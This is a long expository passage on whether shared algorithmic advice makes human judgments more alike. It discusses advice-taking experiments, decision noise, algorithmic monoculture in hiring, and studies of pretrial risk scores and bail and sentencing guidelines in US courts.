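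These findings are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm's advice with other people's, whereas most participants in the aversion studies chose between an algorithm and themselves. When Logg and colleagues also offered that choice, the preference for algorithms weakened. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their judgments less accurate. Even the lay participants gave almost perfect advice a weight of only 0.45.

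How much weight people give algorithmic advice also depends on the task. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments in which 1,500 participants counted the faces in photographs of crowds. They gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a crowd, and the difference was larger for hard photographs than for easy ones. But poor advice reduced the weight by more than 14 percentage points when it came from an algorithm and by 11 when it came from a crowd. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists subjective tasks, high stakes and opaque methods as further causes of aversion to algorithms. Subjectivity alone can't be enough to cause it, given the result on romantic attraction.

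Recent work on language models is also mixed. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the quality of AI-written advice almost half a standard deviation higher when it was labeled as an expert's than when it had no label. But participants in the charity experiment knew they were talking to a language model and still rated it above human advisers. Their donations did not change, which shows that ratings are a poor guide to influence.

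Letting people adjust an algorithm's output may make their judgments less independent. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. Staff who can adjust a score may therefore make final decisions closer to it than staff who must choose between the score and their own judgment.

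### The argument from unequal trust

The same advice can even make two people's judgments less alike if one adopts it and the other ignores it. Suppose two doctors both estimate a patient's risk at 40%, and a program estimates it at 60%. If one doctor adopts the program's figure and the other keeps to 40%, the advice has created a 20-point disagreement.

People's responses to advice do vary this much. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several advice experiments, including Logg and colleagues', and found that the weights people gave advice clustered around ignoring it, compromising and adopting it. Participants in the larger analysis by Helmer and colleagues also differed greatly, though they fairly rarely adopted advice outright.

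The model of a shared adviser introduced earlier can show how much difference this preserves. There, the average squared difference between two unaided people's estimates is 1.6. If weights vary at random, with mean m and variance v, then after advice

average squared difference = 1.6(1 − m)² + 4v

In Logg and colleagues' photograph experiment, the weights on algorithmic advice had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.37, so their variance, v, is about 0.137. If everyone had given the advice a weight of 0.45, the squared difference would fall by 70%, to 0.48. With the observed spread in weights, it falls by only 36%, to 1.03, so the spread cuts the reduction by about half.

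Error correlation is lower too, at 0.34 instead of 0.52, but only because unequal trust raises each person's own error variance from 0.51 to 0.78. The covariance between two people's errors depends only on the average weight, so it is 0.26 in both cases. A very large group gains nothing from the extra disagreement, and a panel of three does worse, with an error variance of 0.43 instead of 0.34.

This calculation assumes that people's trust in advice is unrelated to how much they know. If people resist advice mainly when they know better, their disagreement is worth more, and Yaniv's results suggest that this is sometimes the case. But some of the independence that people keep is less useful because it comes from overconfidence. In a study by Caplin and colleagues, 732 participants judged whether people in photographs were over 21, and some had help from an AI that was more accurate than the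 average participant. Among people of equal ability, those with a more accurate idea of their own ability gained more from the AI. The less able participants also tended to misjudge themselves more, which limited their gains. Caplin and colleagues calculate that without such misjudgments, the AI would have narrowed the gap in performance between participants by nearly twice as much.

### When people stop discounting

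Discounting advice protects a group best when its members ignore the advice on different cases and for their own reasons. Difficulty works against this because it affects everyone at once. In the first experiment by Bogert and colleagues, the weight participants put on advice was about 0.15 higher for hard photographs than for easy ones. If this holds elsewhere, people rely more on a shared adviser in hard cases, where its mistakes most need catching.

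People may also give better systems more weight, but only if they know that the systems are better. The descriptions that raised the weight of advice in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* indicated how good the adviser was likely to be. The ChatBench workers responded to GPT-4o and Llama in much the same way, although one was clearly more accurate. Reputation may therefore affect people's independence more than accuracy does, and people could give a system with a good reputation too much weight on the tasks it does badly.

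The evidence on haste is weaker, because none of these experiments tested the effect of a deadline. In Bogert and colleagues' first experiment, people who received algorithmic advice spent less time per photograph than those who received a crowd's advice, except on the first photograph, before any advice had appeared. They also became more confident in their initial guesses, so their speed did not simply reflect a loss of confidence in their own judgment.

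Haste may matter for a more basic reason. Judge–adviser experiments, like ChatBench, make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Yaniv proposes that people discount advice because they remember the reasons for their own answer. If so, a doctor who sees the recommendation as soon as they open a file may have far fewer reasons of their own to weigh against it.

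## The view that agreement is what advice is for

People who fear uniform advice and people who expect humans to resist it usually assume that independence is worth keeping, but a third group sees independence as the problem that advice should solve. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that organizations should treat like cases alike, so that a defendant's sentence or a patient's diagnosis does not depend on who happens to be on duty. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from the book, gives the example of US asylum judges who received their cases at random, where one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%.

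The argument's proponents accept that it has limits. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that it applies where an organization makes judgments and wants to speak with one voice. Nobody wants all film reviewers to agree, and specialists on a team should notice different things.

### Three kinds of noise

The best-known evidence about judges comes from interviews with US federal judges in 1979. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, gave the judges 16 invented cases of bank robbery or fraud, each described by seven facts, such as the offender's age and criminal record. For each case, the judges named the sentence the offender should serve. The 208 judges gave an average prison term of seven years. According to Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, the terms that two randomly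 chosen judges gave for the same case differed by an average of more than three and a half years.

Kahneman and his co-authors call this kind of exercise a noise audit, and they divide noise into three kinds. Level noise is a difference between people's averages, as when one judge is generally harsh and another lenient. Pattern noise arises when people respond differently to particular cases. A judge who is harsh overall may be gentle with fraudsters, while a lenient colleague is not. Occasion noise is variation within one person's judgments. When software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, their two estimates differed by 71% on average.

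In the judges' survey, differences between the cases explained 45% of the variance in prison terms. The judges' general severity explained 21%, and their individual reactions to single features of a case explained 22.8%. The identity of the judge therefore mattered about as much as the facts of the case. Judges differed most in their reactions to the type of crime, because they disagreed about how serious fraud is compared with bank robbery. Each judge sentenced each case only once, so the survey could not measure occasion noise separately.

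Clancy and colleagues treat their figures as indicators rather than exact measures, since the cases were hypothetical and more information might have reduced the disagreement. Kahneman and his co-authors expect real courts to be noisier, because real cases are more complex. TRAC's *Examining Current Federal Sentencing Practices* analyzed more than 370,000 cases from 2007 to 2011 and found that judges in the same courthouse could differ greatly in their typical sentences for similar cases.

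AI advice should affect the three kinds of noise differently. A risk score that is always the same for the same file should reduce occasion noise, because a judge gets the same advice on good days and bad. If the score always gives a criminal record the same weight, it should also reduce pattern noise. But level noise may remain, because each judge still decides how much risk justifies detention.

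Advice also has no effect unless people follow it, and the history of American sentencing guidelines is discouraging here. The guidelines date from 1984 and became advisory in 2005. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise then returned to roughly its previous level, and that judges were happier.

### Why less noise means less error

Equal treatment is one reason to reduce noise, and accuracy is another. For judgments that have a right answer, bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Then

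mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Reducing noise reduces the average squared error even if the bias stays the same. In a 2015 audit, Kahneman and his co-authors asked 48 underwriters at an insurance company to set premiums for the same risks. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. These mistakes do not cancel out, because the company loses customers when a premium is too high and loses money on claims when it is too low.

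Suppose the right premium for a policy is 100, and underwriters' quotes average 110 with a standard deviation of 30. They all then see the same recommendation and move their quotes halfway towards it.

| | Average quote | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 110 | 30 | 1,000 |
| No advice, bias removed | 100 | 30 | 900 |
| Advice of 110 | 110 | 15 | 325 |
| Advice of 130 | 120 | 15 | 625 |
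| Advice of 150 | 130 | 15 | 1,125 |

Advice with the same bias as the underwriters cuts the mean squared error by two-thirds, far more than removing the bias would. Even a recommendation of 130 makes the typical underwriter more accurate. The recommendation reduces accuracy only if it is more than about 46 too high.

*Metawisdom of the Crowd* defends diversity with a rearranged form of the error equation. The bias is the error of the underwriters' average quote, and the squared noise is the variance of their quotes. A company that sells each policy at one underwriter's price should try to reduce the sum of squared bias and squared noise. If it averages many quotes instead, only the bias matters. Advice of 130 cuts a typical underwriter's squared error from 1,000 to 625 but raises the average quote's squared error from 100 to 400.

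*Noise* recommends averaging as one remedy. In the example, averaging four independent quotes would halve the standard deviation, as the advice does, but without adding an adviser's mistakes. Sibony told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro, in *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, that people should judge independently before anyone combines their answers. In the same interview, Kahneman criticized case conferences where one person prepares the case, because this gives everyone else a focus for agreement. An AI summary that everyone reads beforehand could easily do the same. The argument for shared advice is therefore strongest where nobody will pay four underwriters to quote independently.

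A noise audit, like kappa, doesn't require a right answer, so in the example it would score advice of 110 and advice of 150 the same. Sunstein (2022) argues in *Governing by Algorithm* that algorithms prevent unequal treatment by eliminating noise, but accepts that they can perpetuate discrimination if their data reflect it. Judges who rely on such an algorithm could become both more consistent and more discriminatory.

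Judges may have much to gain from better predictions. The Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) reports that the strictest bail judges do not reserve their strictness for the riskiest defendants. If they did, they could reduce crime by the same amount while jailing only 48.2% as many people. Judges could gain this much by ranking defendants better, but they may gain less if they treat a ranking only as advice.

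Sentencing is a harder case than bail because it is not mainly a prediction. *Noise* says that the error equation does not apply to evaluative judgments, which have no true value to measure errors against (Hai-Jew, 2023, *Book review*). Much of the disagreement in the judges' survey was of this kind. Of the judges asked about their main goal in one fraud case, 34% wanted to deter the offender from reoffending, 26% wanted to deter other people, and 26% wanted to lock the offender up to keep them from committing crimes. Judges who called themselves liberal also gave less prison time. Equal treatment is still a good reason to reduce such differences, but an algorithm that does so has to favour some of these goals over others.

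### One algorithm for a whole market

*Noise* is mainly about differences within an organization. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider what happens when every organization in a market uses the same algorithm. Raghavan had earlier proved with Kleinberg that a shared ranking can leave competing firms worse off, but he and Hedden, a philosopher, now argue that the common objections to sharing an algorithm are weaker than critics suppose. They mostly discuss hiring and assume the algorithms make the decisions. They reason that if complete uniformity is fairly harmless, partial uniformity probably is too.

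Critics fear that an applicant whom the shared algorithm rates poorly won't find a job anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs determines how many people go without one. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up jobless whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Firms that share one still hire different people, because once one firm has taken the top candidate, the next takes the runner-up.

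A shared algorithm might still exclude an entire social group. One algorithm is more likely to rank a whole group at the bottom than 90 different algorithms are, but with 90 different rankings people can miss out without being at the bottom of any. For example, someone whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm hires a different favourite. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, sharing one guarantees that a group is shut out, and using different algorithms may prevent this. If no algorithm ranks a whole group last, sharing one guarantees that no group is shut out, but using different algorithms could still exclude a group by accident. Hedden and Raghavan consider neither assumption obviously more realistic. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect when outcomes follow from a single ranking.

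Variety also does not ensure that different people miss out each year. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each hires its first choice, so B is left without a job. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms again hire A and C, and B still has no job.

Another version of the objection is that everyone deserves some chance. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires this when candidates differ in merit, but argue that even if it does, a shared algorithm could be fairer. If two candidates deserve chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger one comes closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

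Most of this defence depends on a fixed number of places. It extends fairly well to loans and university admissions, but Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. In those fields, one person's bad luck need not benefit anyone else. If doctors who share a program all miss a patient's tumour, no other patient gains a correct diagnosis as a result.

Hedden and Raghavan find that arguments about agency both support and oppose using separate algorithms. With separate algorithms, a rejected applicant can improve their application and try elsewhere. But separate algorithms also reward people who can send more applications, who tend to be wealthier. A shared algorithm gives everyone the same target, which may encourage applicants to raise their scores without becoming better candidates. Averaging several algorithms reduces that temptation. A trick that adds ten points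 to one of ten scores raises the average by one point, while training that adds three points to every score raises it by three.

### When variety is more informative

Hedden and Raghavan take the objections about information more seriously. Firms with separate algorithms collectively have more evidence about the candidates than firms that share one. Under certain assumptions, including independent errors, if a market has enough separate algorithms, its firms are almost certain to hire only the best candidates.

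Their main reply is that a shared algorithm can be an ensemble, which combines the outputs of many other algorithms. They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates whose true values had a standard deviation of 1. Each algorithm estimated these values with a random error whose standard deviation was 0.5. Firms made the best hires when they all used the average of the algorithms' estimates, slightly worse hires when each used a separate algorithm, and the worst hires when they all used a single ordinary algorithm. The ensemble did best because every hiring decision drew on all the evidence instead of one firm's share of it.

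The simulation assumes independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan themselves consider implausible. Averaging ten algorithms would reduce the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.16 if their errors were independent, but only to 0.40 if their errors correlated at 0.6. Correlated errors therefore weaken the case for both ensembles and variety.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that competition limits the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates the shared algorithm misses. They cite a proof that when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the result is worth at least half as much as the best possible one. Half is a weak guarantee, though they say the loss can be much smaller.

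Hedden and Raghavan consider a lack of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection. Doctors might choose between two drugs by picking the one with the better record so far. If the better drug has an unlucky start, doctors who share a single record may all abandon it and never discover their mistake. Separate groups of doctors, each with its own record, give the drug several chances. They prove that in this kind of setting, over a long enough period, people who share one record are more likely to misidentify the better option.

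The problem is less serious when some people don't follow the recommendations, because their choices produce the missing evidence. A hospital that eliminated every override as noise could therefore stop its adviser from learning. Hiring also forces some exploration, since firms can't all employ the same person. But in simulations of 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, separate algorithms still did better than a single ordinary one. An ensemble chose better candidates than either, and left about as few candidates misjudged as the separate algorithms did.

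Hedden and Raghavan therefore concede that variety is better for information when the shared algorithm is only as good as each of those it replaces. An ensemble can overcome this disadvantage but may be impractical. Combining the judgments of hiring managers at many firms would require asking all of them about every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

### One decision-maker or several

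The main objection to this view is that differences in judgment that count as noise within one office can protect against error across several, because decision-makers can catch or average out one another's mistakes. The reply is that this helps only people whose cases reach more than one decision-maker.

Many institutions leave a case to one person, at least at first. A single judge usually sets bail or passes sentence in American federal courts. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in an article also titled *Noise*, list emergency physicians, underwriters and credit-rating appraisers among the professionals whom organizations assign to cases more or less arbitrarily. Other institutions combine or compare judgments. Economists average forecasts, appeal courts sit as panels, and some breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. Sibony and Sunstein, in their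 summary of the book *Noise*, mention hospitals that ask five or six doctors and take the majority or average view.

Some institutions do both, and then the value of shared advice depends on how many cases go to review. Suppose each officer at an insurance company wrongly refuses 10% of valid claims, and the officers' mistakes are independent. The company introduces a program that halves this rate, but all the officers now wrongly refuse the same 5%. If nobody can ask for a review, the program halves the number of wrongful refusals. If a second officer reviews every refusal, the program raises the share of valid claims that end in refusal from 1% to 5%. Overall, the program reduces wrongful refusals only if fewer than about 56% of wrongly refused claimants would ask for a review.

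Defenders of agreement can answer that a company which wants a real check should hide the program's output from the reviewer, rather than rely on first-line officers to disagree by accident. That would protect claimants, but accidental disagreement can also reveal mistakes that a whole profession shares. Kahneman and his co-authors note that some child-protection managers are much readier than others to place children in foster care, and that the children these managers place are more likely to have poor outcomes later, including delinquency and low earnings. Researchers can make such comparisons because managers disagree about similar children. If a shared risk score led every manager to the same decisions, it would be much harder to discover that they were all placing too many children.

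## Do judges who see the same risk score decide more alike?

American judges have used risk scores since at least the early 1980s, so courts are a good place to test whether shared advice makes decisions more alike. The scores change some decisions, but judges follow them so unevenly that large differences between judges remain. Researchers have rarely measured whether those differences shrank after courts introduced the scores.

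Bail judges, like the sentencing judges in the 1979 survey, differ in their decisions even without advice. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that some bail judges consistently imposed stricter conditions than others, even after the researchers adjusted for the recorded facts of each case.

### How a score reaches the judge

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant can go home before trial. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, or set money bail, a sum the defendant must put up to leave jail. In many courts, a pretrial services agency first completes a risk assessment, and the judge receives the result.

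*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes the risk assessment used in a large mid-Atlantic city. The assessment adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age, past convictions and pending charges. One total indicates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date, and another indicates the risk of a new arrest. Each total becomes a score from 1 to 6, and the two scores together determine whether the recommendation is release, release with check-ins, or detention. A score of 6 for new arrests always leads to a recommendation of detention.

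The judge sees the scores and the recommendation in a report that also lists the charges, the defendant's race and gender, and any concerns the pretrial officer has. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes. Two judges with the same case would therefore read the same report and hear little else, which should make them more likely to agree.

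Most risk assessment tools used in criminal courts are conventional statistical formulas, according to a review of the research by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), *Man and Machine*. They found only one real-world use of advanced machine learning, by Pennsylvania's parole board. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the best-known tools, simply adds up whole-number weights for nine risk factors.

Simple formulas predict moderately well. Researchers often measure accuracy by the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a person who goes on to reoffend or miss court than to one who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. An earlier review of six pretrial tools, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found values between 0.64 and 0.73. More complex methods are not clearly better, perhaps because the tools use only a few facts about each defendant. In the mid-Atlantic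 city, the points system performed about as well as a machine-learning model.

A risk score is a prediction, and courts that use the same tool can still disagree about how much risk justifies detention. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* examined 29 Indiana counties that used the same tool. Each had a matrix, a grid that converts the risk score and the charge into a suggested decision. The matrices differed in structure and in the options they offered, and they gave the charge more weight than the score. Judges in neighbouring counties could therefore see the same score and receive different advice.

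### Influence and convergence

Whether a risk score makes judges' decisions more alike depends on which judges respond to it. Suppose one judge releases 30% of defendants without money bail, another releases 70%, and their cases are similar. A new tool recommends release for 80%. If both judges move halfway towards that figure, they end at 55% and 75%, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20. The gap falls to 15 points if only the strict judge moves, but grows to 45 if only the lenient judge does.

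If two judges both release 50% of defendants and only one of them moves halfway to 80%, that judge now releases 65%, and their rates differ by 15 points. Total releases rise in all four cases, so a rise in releases after a court adopts a tool does not show that its judges decide more alike.

A recommendation can also make judges agree less about a single defendant. Suppose that ten judges consider someone with a low risk score, and that eight of them would set money bail. Of the 45 possible pairs of judges, 29 (64%) agree. The tool then recommends release without money bail, and three of the eight change their minds and follow it. The judges are now evenly split, and only 20 pairs (44%) agree, although every judge who switched moved towards the recommendation. Agreement would exceed its original level only if at least seven of the eight switched.

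Two judges with the same release rate can also disagree about which defendants to release. But real courts assign each case to one judge, so researchers usually have to compare judges' averages over similar caseloads.

### Virginia: a recommendation at a cutoff

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. If the score fell below a cutoff, the state's sentencing guidelines recommended diversion, meaning a punishment other than jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac 2019, final version 2024) compared offenders just below the cutoff with those just above it, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups should be almost identical except for the recommendation, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff is good evidence of the recommendation's effect.

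Offenders who barely qualified for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed one, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges paid attention to the recommendation, but fewer than half of all the people recommended for diversion received it.

An effect of 6 points limits how much more alike judges' decisions could become. If the recommendation never made a judge harsher, it changed the decision to incarcerate for about six in every hundred offenders near the cutoff. Two typical judges considering the same hundred offenders could then agree on at most 12 more of them, and on fewer if the recommendation changed both judges' minds about the same people.

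Scores also affected people further from the cutoff. Sentences became longer for offenders with high scores and shorter for those with low ones, while the overall incarceration rate stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time, so any convergence in the early years may have faded.

Judges departed from the tool most systematically when they sentenced young people. Youth strongly predicts reoffending, so young offenders tend to get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, the probability of incarceration for young offenders would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. These departures need not make judges' decisions less alike, because many judges override the tool for the same reason.

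A cutoff also creates a new inequality between defendants. Two people whose scores differ by one point, on opposite sides of the cutoff, are nearly alike, but one has a markedly lower chance of prison. Judges can therefore agree more with each other about each case and still treat similar defendants differently.

### Kentucky: cover for lenient decisions

Judges in Kentucky already had access to defendants' risk levels in June 2011, when the state made no money bail the recommended default for defendants at low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. High-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation, were the comparison group.

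Lenient decisions, those that set no money bail, rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. This figure overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the new policy also required judges to consider the risk level, and some had not done so before. Albright therefore looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation does not. The difference in judges' decisions there suggested that they had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. After correcting for this, the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

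Albright argues that a recommendation can matter even to a judge who already knows the risk, because a judge who followed it can share the blame with the people who designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. Judges in Virginia described a similar concern to Stevenson and Doleac, saying that a judge faces larger consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

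Defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no recorded risk factors provide a test of this explanation. They were so obviously low-risk that their scores gave judges almost no new information. The share of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

If Albright is right, judges can decide more alike without agreeing more about the defendant. A strict judge may still think that someone is dangerous but release them because the recommendation would shield the judge from some of the blame for a mistake. Judges would probably keep deciding alike only as long as they had that protection. Albright cites a study of US immigration detention in which release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the removal may not explain the whole fall.

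### How unevenly judges follow the advice

Even after Kentucky's reform, most judges usually rejected the lenient default. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. When judges are lenient in fewer than half of cases, more leniency can reduce agreement. For example, if every judge had the same chance of being lenient in every case, and that chance rose from 25% to 37%, the share of cases on which two judges agreed would fall from 63% to 53%.

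The median judge in Virginia diverted about 40% of the offenders whom the tool recommended for diversion. *Judging Risk* found that 42% of Virginia's eligible low-risk offenders received an alternative sentence in 2016, with "extremely wide variation" between judges and between judicial circuits.

Part of the reason may be that judges understood the tool differently. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research in which Virginia's judges differed greatly in their attitudes to risk assessment and their knowledge of it. It also reports that judges in Kentucky ignored lenient recommendations for Black defendants more often than for similar white defendants, and that racial disparities in pretrial release grew. Advice can therefore widen the gap in how defendants with the same score are treated, even if every judge receives it.

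In a report for the research institute RAND, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) measured how often individual judges followed recommendations to release defendants. Fifteen per cent of judges followed them less than 40% of the time, while 22% did so more than 70% of the time. Judges who rejected a recommendation often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, area and previous occupation helped to predict adherence, but everything the researchers observed about the judges still left half of the variation unexplained.

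These figures show large differences between judges who receive the same kind of advice, but they do not measure how much the advice influenced anyone. A lenient judge who never looked at the tool would still appear to follow most of its recommendations to release. Some of the variation in adherence therefore probably reflects how strict each judge already was. To separate that from the influence of the advice, researchers would need to know how each judge decided similar cases before the tool was introduced.

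In the RAND report, judges with high adherence to the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges with low adherence, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. This suggests that if strict judges followed the recommendations more often, their release rates would move closer to those of lenient judges, and they would release more people before trial without an increase in crime.

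### What judges add when they override

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and early 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations overall (12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain). The tool still affected their decisions, because the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

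An override rate limits how often judges can disagree but does not measure how often they do. If each judge had a 54% chance of overriding any recommendation to detain, independently of the others, two judges would agree in 50% of these cases. If all of them overrode the same 54% of recommendations, they would always agree. For recommendations to release, the corresponding range is 79% to 100%. Judges read the same report, so they probably agree more often than the lower figures suggest.

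To test whether the overrides were useful, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge had released 80% of defendants, for example, they asked how many of the 80% with the lowest scores would have missed court or faced a new arrest. They couldn't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so they could use evidence from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

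When judges overrode the tool, 90% of them did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points.

Better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the tool left out. The worse judges gave too much weight to facts with little predictive value, such as an address in another state. The risk score also did not remove occasion noise, since the worse judges became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

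These results support both sides of the dispute over independence. The judges' independence from the tool was mostly harmful, so greater uniformity would have improved their decisions. But a rule against overrides would also have stopped the few judges who could correct the tool from doing so, and a court could not identify those judges by counting how often each one departed from it.

### The evidence on modest effects

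Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. They cite the first randomized field trial, in which judges saw the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and not in others. Judges followed its recommendations about 70% of the time, but they wrongly released or wrongly restricted defendants at rates that did not differ significantly from those in cases without the tool. The trial covered 1,891 cases, which the reviewers consider a reasonable size.

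Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also discuss an earlier analysis of 22 observational studies, which found lower rates of incarceration after courts adopted risk assessments. This evidence is weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In a laboratory experiment, people asked to predict reoffending changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign that judges rely on the tools too much, and they cite the tools' declining use in Virginia as evidence against growing automation bias.

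Their review covers accuracy, incarceration, reoffending and race, but it reports no direct estimate of how variation between judges changed after a court adopted a tool. Modest average effects do not show whether judges decided more alike, because a tool could bring the decisions of harsh and lenient judges closer together without changing the average.

The review is also limited to predictive tools. Unlike a risk score, a language model may give two judges different answers about the same case, and it can supply legal arguments. The modest effects of risk scores are therefore weak evidence about how language models will affect judges' decisions.

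### A randomized experiment in Philadelphia

An experiment that began in January 1981 comes closest to a direct test. Philadelphia's Municipal Court had worked with two criminologists, John Goldkamp and Michael Gottfredson, to develop bail guidelines. The guidelines were a grid with 15 levels of charge seriousness and five levels of statistical risk. Each of the 75 cells gave a range of suggested decisions, based partly on the judges' past decisions. Judges could depart from the range if they gave a reason.

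The researchers randomly chose eight judges to use the grid and eight to set bail as usual. The National Institute of Justice's *Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail* (Goldkamp and Gottfredson, 1984) compares their decisions over the following 14 months. To keep the caseloads comparable, it uses 120 cases for each judge, split equally among six classes of charge. The judges' individual rates can be used to calculate the average gap between pairs of judges in each group.

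| | Judges with guidelines | Judges without |
|---|---|---|
| Judges in the analysis | 7 | 8 |
| Cases | 840 | 960 |
| Decisions within the suggested range | 76% | 57% |
| Defendants released without cash bail | 44% | 44% |
| Lowest and highest judge | 36% and 61% | 28% and 62% |
| Average gap between two judges | 9 points | 14 points |
| Defendants detained for more than a day | 27% | 27% |
| Lowest and highest judge | 23% and 33% | 21% and 40% |
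| Average gap between two judges | 4 points | 6 points |

The two groups released and detained the same proportions of defendants, so a study that compared only averages would have found no effect. But the judges with guidelines differed less from one another on both measures. With so few judges, chance could easily produce differences of this size. The researchers also dropped one judge from the guidelines group because they doubted that the judge had been able to use the grid, which may have made the group look more uniform.

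Bail amounts provide stronger evidence of consistency. Among defendants facing the most serious felony charges, the middle half of bail amounts spanned $3,650 with guidelines and $9,350 without. Across all cases, the variance was more than twice as large without guidelines. Goldkamp and Gottfredson also found smaller variance with guidelines in eight of the ten most common combinations of charge and risk. These comparisons pool the decisions of several judges, so the guidelines may have reduced differences between judges, inconsistency in each judge's own decisions, or both.

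The statistical risk level seems to have contributed little to this. Charge and risk together explained only slightly more of the variation in bail amounts among judges with guidelines than among those without, and the researchers were surprised by how little risk mattered. The suggested range may have mattered more than the prediction, which would fit Albright's later findings in Kentucky.

Philadelphia's guidelines were voluntary, but the circumstances made judges more likely to accept them. A committee of the court's own judges had helped design them, and the suggested decisions stayed close to existing practice. Judges may be more resistant to a statewide tool that recommends much more lenient decisions than they have been making.

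### What binding guidelines achieved

The US federal sentencing guidelines, which took effect in November 1987, show what happens when judges have much less choice. Like AI advice, they give judges who face the same facts the same recommendation, though they don't use AI. The recommendation comes from a table with 258 boxes, which combines the seriousness of the offence with the offender's criminal record. Each box contains a range of sentences whose upper end is 25% above its lower end, and in the early years judges could go outside it only in limited circumstances.

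*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared how much judges' sentences differed before and after the change. Many federal districts assign cases at random, so judges in the same office should receive similar cases, and persistent differences in their average sentences should be due to the judges themselves. The average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 and by about 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93.

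The relative gap therefore fell by about a third, but the gap in months fell by only a fifth, because sentences had become longer overall. The guidelines may not have caused all of the change, since Congress introduced high minimum sentences for many crimes in the same period, which also limited judges' choices. Prosecutors could still influence a sentence by choosing which charges to bring, a source of variation that Anderson and colleagues did not measure.

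Even binding rules removed only roughly a third of the relative gap between judges. In Philadelphia, the average gap in release rates was also about a third smaller among judges who had guidelines, although that estimate is far less certain. The comparison suggests that courts should not expect an optional score to make all judges decide alike, especially if its recommendations leave room for different views about the purpose of punishment.

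Guidelines can also make judges follow a mistake. Albright describes a 2012 study in which Bushway, Owens and Piehl examined cases with miscalculated sentence recommendations. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low still affected the sentences judges imposed.

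## Do clinicians agree more, and do they agree on the machine's errors?

Clinicians usually agree more with one another when they have seen the same AI output. They often become more accurate too, but many of their remaining mistakes are ones the AI also makes. The evidence is more direct in medicine than in the courts because researchers can show the same image to a dozen clinicians.

### Reading the same images twice

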